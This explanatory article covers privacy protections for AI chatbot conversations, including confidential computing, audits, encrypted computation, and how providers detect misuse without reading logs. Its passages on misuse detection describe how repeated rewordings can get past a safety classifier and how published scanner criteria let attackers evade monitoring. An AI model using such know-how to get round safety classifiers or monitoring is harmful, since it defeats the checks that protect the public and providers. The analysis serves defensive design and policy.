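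All this protects only what happens inside the sealed area. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) gives the example of someone who runs a personal assistant on a sealed cloud server but has it send prompts to Claude. Anthropic can read those prompts even though the cloud company can't.

Confidential computing slows models only slightly. A 2024 benchmark of Nvidia's H100 chips by researchers at Phala, which sells confidential computing, found that the protected mode slowed typical language-model requests by less than 7%. The bigger drawbacks are the engineering work and the loss of readable data for training and advertising. AI developers also have their own reason to invest in it, because the same hardware can hide model weights from whoever operates the servers. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* covers both uses.

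### Apple, Meta and Google

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for an iPhone's own model. It first ran only on Apple's chips in Apple's data centres. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the company extended it in 2026 to Google's data centres, which use Nvidia graphics processors and Intel chips. Google owns these machines, but Apple's devices trust only software that Apple has approved.

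Apple added two defences for hardware it doesn't own. It keeps a public ledger of every machine, so nobody can add one unnoticed. For the most sensitive components, attestation depends on at least two independent manufacturers, so a thief who stole one manufacturer's signing key could not fake an attestation. Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections during a preview in the summer. Axios points out that none of them apply when a user chooses to send a request to ChatGPT.

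Meta announced Incognito Chat for WhatsApp and its Meta AI app in May 2026. It runs on a system called Private Processing, whose steps Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) sets out in detail:

1. The phone obtains an anonymous credential, which proves that it is running the real WhatsApp without revealing whose phone it is.
2. It connects through another company's relay, which hides its IP address from Meta.
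3. It checks the server's signed report against a log kept by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company.
4. It encrypts the question with a temporary key shared only with that server.
5. The server answers and keeps nothing, so the phone has to send the earlier part of the conversation again with each new question.

The last step suggests a way to combine privacy with memory. A phone could store the facts about its owner that a chatbot needs and supply them when relevant, without the provider building its own profile. If the owner lost the phone, they would lose those facts too unless they had an encrypted backup.

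Meta describes gaps in its own design. If the model needs current information, it can send Meta up to five plain-text search queries per prompt, each of up to 100 characters. Meta passes them on to a search engine without the user's identity, but if the sales director asks whether a customer can pay its bills, the query may well contain the customer's name. Users can turn searching off. When a model needs several graphics processors, current hardware also doesn't encrypt the data travelling between them. To protect this data, Meta relies partly on the speed of the links and the lack of commercial equipment for tapping them.

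Google announced its equivalent in November 2025, in Yagnik's *Private AI Compute* (2025), and first used it for features on its Pixel phones. According to InfoQ (2025), the system combines protected AMD processors with a hardened version of Google's own AI chips. Google says administrators cannot get into the programs running on those chips. The security firm NCC Group reviewed selected parts of the system in 2025. According to The Hacker News (2025), the firm found that someone could, under certain conditions, identify users by studying the timing of messages through the relay. Google considered the risk low because many people use the system at once, which makes one person's traffic hard to pick out.

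### Flaws in the software and attacks on the hardware

The most detailed public test of such a system is an audit of Meta's system by the security firm Trail of Bits. It found 28 problems, eight of them serious. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains several. The server loaded some settings after the processor had computed the hash. A dishonest Meta employee could have used those settings to make the server load spying software, and phones would still have received a valid report. The reports also contained no random number from the phone, so an attacker who broke into one server once could have reused its report and keys on a fake server indefinitely.

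Meta fixed both flaws before launch. It fully resolved 16 of the 28 problems, partly resolved four, and chose to leave eight minor ones unfixed. Trail of Bits concludes that the approach can work but that other companies will probably make the same mistakes. The audit is good evidence about the version Trail of Bits examined, but Meta has changed the system since, and most recently revised its technical description in October 2026.

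In 2025 several academic teams also broke this kind of hardware by getting physical access to it. They connected their own equipment to the memory of servers with Intel or AMD chips and extracted protected data. Some of them also obtained keys used to sign attestation reports. Intel and AMD replied that they don't design these products to withstand someone with physical access. Operators therefore have to add their own protection, such as locked cages and cameras. Apple keeps a ledger of its machines, and Meta limits which individual processors phones will trust.

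Physical attacks are harder for a foreign hacker than for a provider, which controls the building. The anonymous connection is the main obstacle, because it prevents an insider from sending a chosen person's requests to a tampered server. If an insider had tampered with one server in 1,000 and the system assigned requests at random, there would be about a 10% chance that at least one of the sales director's next 100 requests reached a tampered server. The insider would still have to work out from the text whose request it was.

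Unmitigated Risk (2026), a blog whose author supports confidential computing, says that the technology's list of known vulnerabilities grows every year and that attestation does not work well at scale.

### Computing on encrypted data

Fully homomorphic encryption needs no trusted hardware, because the server never decrypts anything. In a toy version, a user who wants to add 7 and 5 in secret adds 100 to the 7 and 40 to the 5, and sends the server 107 and 45. The server returns their sum, 152. The user subtracts 140 to get 12, and the server never receives the original numbers or the answer.

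A language model also needs multiplication, and far more of it. Practical schemes add a small random error when they encrypt each number, and the error grows with every calculation. Before it becomes large enough to make the answer wrong, the server has to run a slow procedure that reduces it without decrypting the data.

THOR, a method published in 2024, took about ten minutes on one graphics processor to run BERT, a 2018 language model with 110 million weights, on a passage of 128 tokens (words or parts of words). Cachemir, published in early 2026, takes just under 100 seconds to produce one token with a model of eight billion weights. Without encryption, the same model produces perhaps 50 to 100 tokens a second on a modern graphics processor, which is roughly 5,000 to 10,000 times faster. A 400-token reply with Cachemir would take about 11 hours, and the strongest models are much larger.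 Gloria Z reports that researchers generally consider sealed hardware more practical.

### The measures and the four routes

The table shows how well each measure prevents someone from obtaining conversation text through the provider. In every case, a thief or a court can still try to get the text from the user's own devices.

| Measure | Insider access | Legal compulsion | Theft | Provider's own use |
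|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short retention period | Narrows: only recent chats | Narrows: only recent chats | Narrows: less to copy at once | Leaves open |
| Zero data retention | Narrows: live traffic and exceptions remain | Narrows: few past chats exist | Narrows: live traffic and exceptions remain | Narrows: little to train on or search |
| Customer-held keys | Narrows: the customer can refuse access | Narrows: stored text is unreadable without the key | Narrows: stolen disks are useless | Leaves open while the key service says yes |
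| Local model | Closes | Closes | Closes | Closes |
| Confidential computing with no storage | Narrows: needs a flaw or physical access | Narrows: a court could try to order new software | Narrows: needs a flaw or physical access | Narrows: spying software would appear in the log |
| Encrypted computation | Closes | Closes | Closes | Closes |

Confidential computing leaves an attacker far fewer ways to reach conversations than a short retention period does, because the attacker has to break the system's protections, not just get in before the conversations are deleted. It is also the only measure in the table that protects users of a large, fast model from the company that runs it. With any of these measures except a local model, the provider usually still has the user's account details.

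### Misuse that the provider can't see

A provider that can't read conversations also has trouble finding people who misuse its models. OpenAI exposed the Chinese influence campaign and Anthropic exposed the Russian hacking because their investigators could read what users had typed. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, described a typical case to Axios. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, then in a later conversation asks what security tools can detect. Either question might come from a defender, but together they could be preparation for an attack.

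Victims may also lose evidence. Families who have sued OpenAI over deaths rely on chat logs, as MacRumors (2026) noted when Meta launched Incognito Chat. If a chatbot gave fatal advice in a conversation that nobody stored, the family might never learn of it. eWeek's *WhatsApp’s Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private* reports that Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, raised the same concern about accountability, although he thinks that what people ask an AI should stay private.

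How much detection a provider loses depends on the kind of misuse. A classifier can run inside the sealed hardware and block a dangerous answer immediately, as Meta's does. The classifier is much weaker against an attacker who keeps trying. Suppose each rewording of a forbidden question has a 0.5% chance of getting past it. After 300 attempts, the attacker has a 78% chance of having succeeded at least once. If the system cut the attacker off after ten blocked attempts, the chance would be 5%.

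To cut off a user who keeps making blocked attempts, a provider needs to store only a count of the attempts, not the questions. But the system has to link those attempts to the same person, and Meta's anonymous credentials hide that link. A provider could limit how many credentials each account gets per day, which would slow an attacker without identifying anyone. An espionage campaign spread across many accounts is harder to stop this way, because detecting it requires comparing what different users asked.

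The article *Meta AI's Incognito Chat* argues that Meta was right to give up human review of flagged chats. Giving up review is reasonable for a text-only assistant that answers questions about health and money, but riskier for an agent that can break into computer networks.

### Automated checks without human readers

OpenAI and Anthropic have each proposed a way to compare conversations over time without staff reading them. OpenAI announced its version, Private Safety Processing, in August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), a business keeps its conversations on its own servers, or on OpenAI's under a key that only the business holds. OpenAI's software scans related conversations for patterns and sends OpenAI only the type and severity of suspected misuse. The business sees the full alert and can show OpenAI the text to appeal.

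Anthropic's version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, also lets customers keep the logs in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. The software analyses a rolling window of traffic for signs of cyberattacks, stolen passwords or work on biological weapons, and Anthropic sends the alerts directly to the customer. Anthropic doesn't charge for the service, but the customer pays its cloud company for storage. Anthropic planned to introduce it in phases from autumn 2026.

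Sending alerts to the customer makes sense for a bank, whose main worry is a thief using an employee's login. It would be a mistake if the customer were the attacker, because the alert would warn them. Anthropic doesn't explain in its announcement what it would learn in that case. OpenAI's plan handles this case better because OpenAI also receives a signal and can close the account, though it may have to decide without seeing the evidence.

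*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* points out that software written by the provider still has to unlock and read the text. When the article appeared, neither company had explained how this would work or published an independent audit. OpenAI has since released a technical paper. According to the article, neither company had said whether someone suing the provider could obtain logs stored on a customer's servers.

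The short signal could also be used for surveillance. The label "suspected cyberattack" reveals little, but the same scanner could attach the label "drafting rules for AI companies" and identify regulators among the users. Customers therefore need to know which labels the scanner can send. Running it inside sealed hardware and listing each version in a public log would let outsiders check this. Gloria Z proposes a similar design, in which a second sealed system decides what to do about flagged conversations.

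But if a provider publishes exactly what its scanner looks for, attackers can avoid detection. Meta's compromise is to let researchers inspect its programs but not its models. They can check that classifier results don't leave the sealed area, but they can't see what the classifiers treat as harmful. Mistakes are also hard to fix in a system that nobody can look into. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, lists appeals, security incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems.

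### Keeping only flagged conversations

A provider could also keep only the conversations its classifiers flag. Suppose that 10,000 of a billion conversations are dangerous, and that a classifier catches 90% of them but also flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. The provider would keep about a million conversations, or 0.1% of the total, so a thief would find far less. But 99% of them would be harmless, and many would concern violence, illness or hacking. The provider would also have deleted 1,000 dangerous conversations, which investigators might have recognised later with more information.

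This works best if the provider keeps flagged conversations just long enough for a person to clear the false alarms. Anthropic, by contrast, can keep business customers' flagged conversations with its strongest models long after it deletes the rest.

### Separate rules for the strongest models

Anthropic requires 30-day storage only for its most capable models, whose misuse could do the most harm, so businesses can still have zero data retention with weaker ones. By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the stored conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers can open them in limited circumstances, such as after a safety flag.

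The trouble with this rule is that customers want the strongest models for their most valuable work. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* reports that many businesses declined to use Claude Fable 5 when it came with compulsory retention. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models with secret puzzles, refused to run its verified tests on the model because Anthropic would have held a copy of the questions.

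Competition makes the rule hard to sustain. Anthropic acknowledged in August that it could lose business if rivals didn't follow, and within days OpenAI promised to keep offering zero data retention on its frontier models. Anthropic then exempted eligible customers until its new safeguards were ready. Customers' demand for privacy pushed both companies to look for safety checks that need less access to conversations, which is good if the checks work. If they don't, a provider that keeps logs for safety loses customers to one that detects less misuse because it monitors less.

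As a middle option for such cases, OpenAI can require a particular customer to let it store encrypted conversations with certain models on its own servers, for automated scanning only. Its staff are not allowed to read them unless the law requires it, so a warrant could still force OpenAI to disclose them.

### Answering a warrant

If police served a warrant on Meta for someone's Incognito Chats, the company could supply account details but not the text, provided the system works as Meta describes. Police would have to search the person's phone instead, which they could do with a known suspect but not in a case like the one in Maine, where they had only a few distinctive prompts and no name. That is a loss to investigators, but the same design would also prevent a search for everyone who had asked about contacting a journalist.

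A court could try to order a provider to change its software so that it kept a suspect's conversations. In 2016 the FBI obtained an order for Apple to write software to help unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple objected, and the government withdrew its request after finding another way in, so no appeals court ruled on it. A provider with a public log would have trouble obeying such an order secretly, because phones would reject the altered version until the log listed it. Since the provider can't direct one person to a chosen server, it would also have to run that version on many servers and collect other people's conversations. It might be easier to send the suspect a changed app that skips the checks, so researchers have to examine the app as well as the server.
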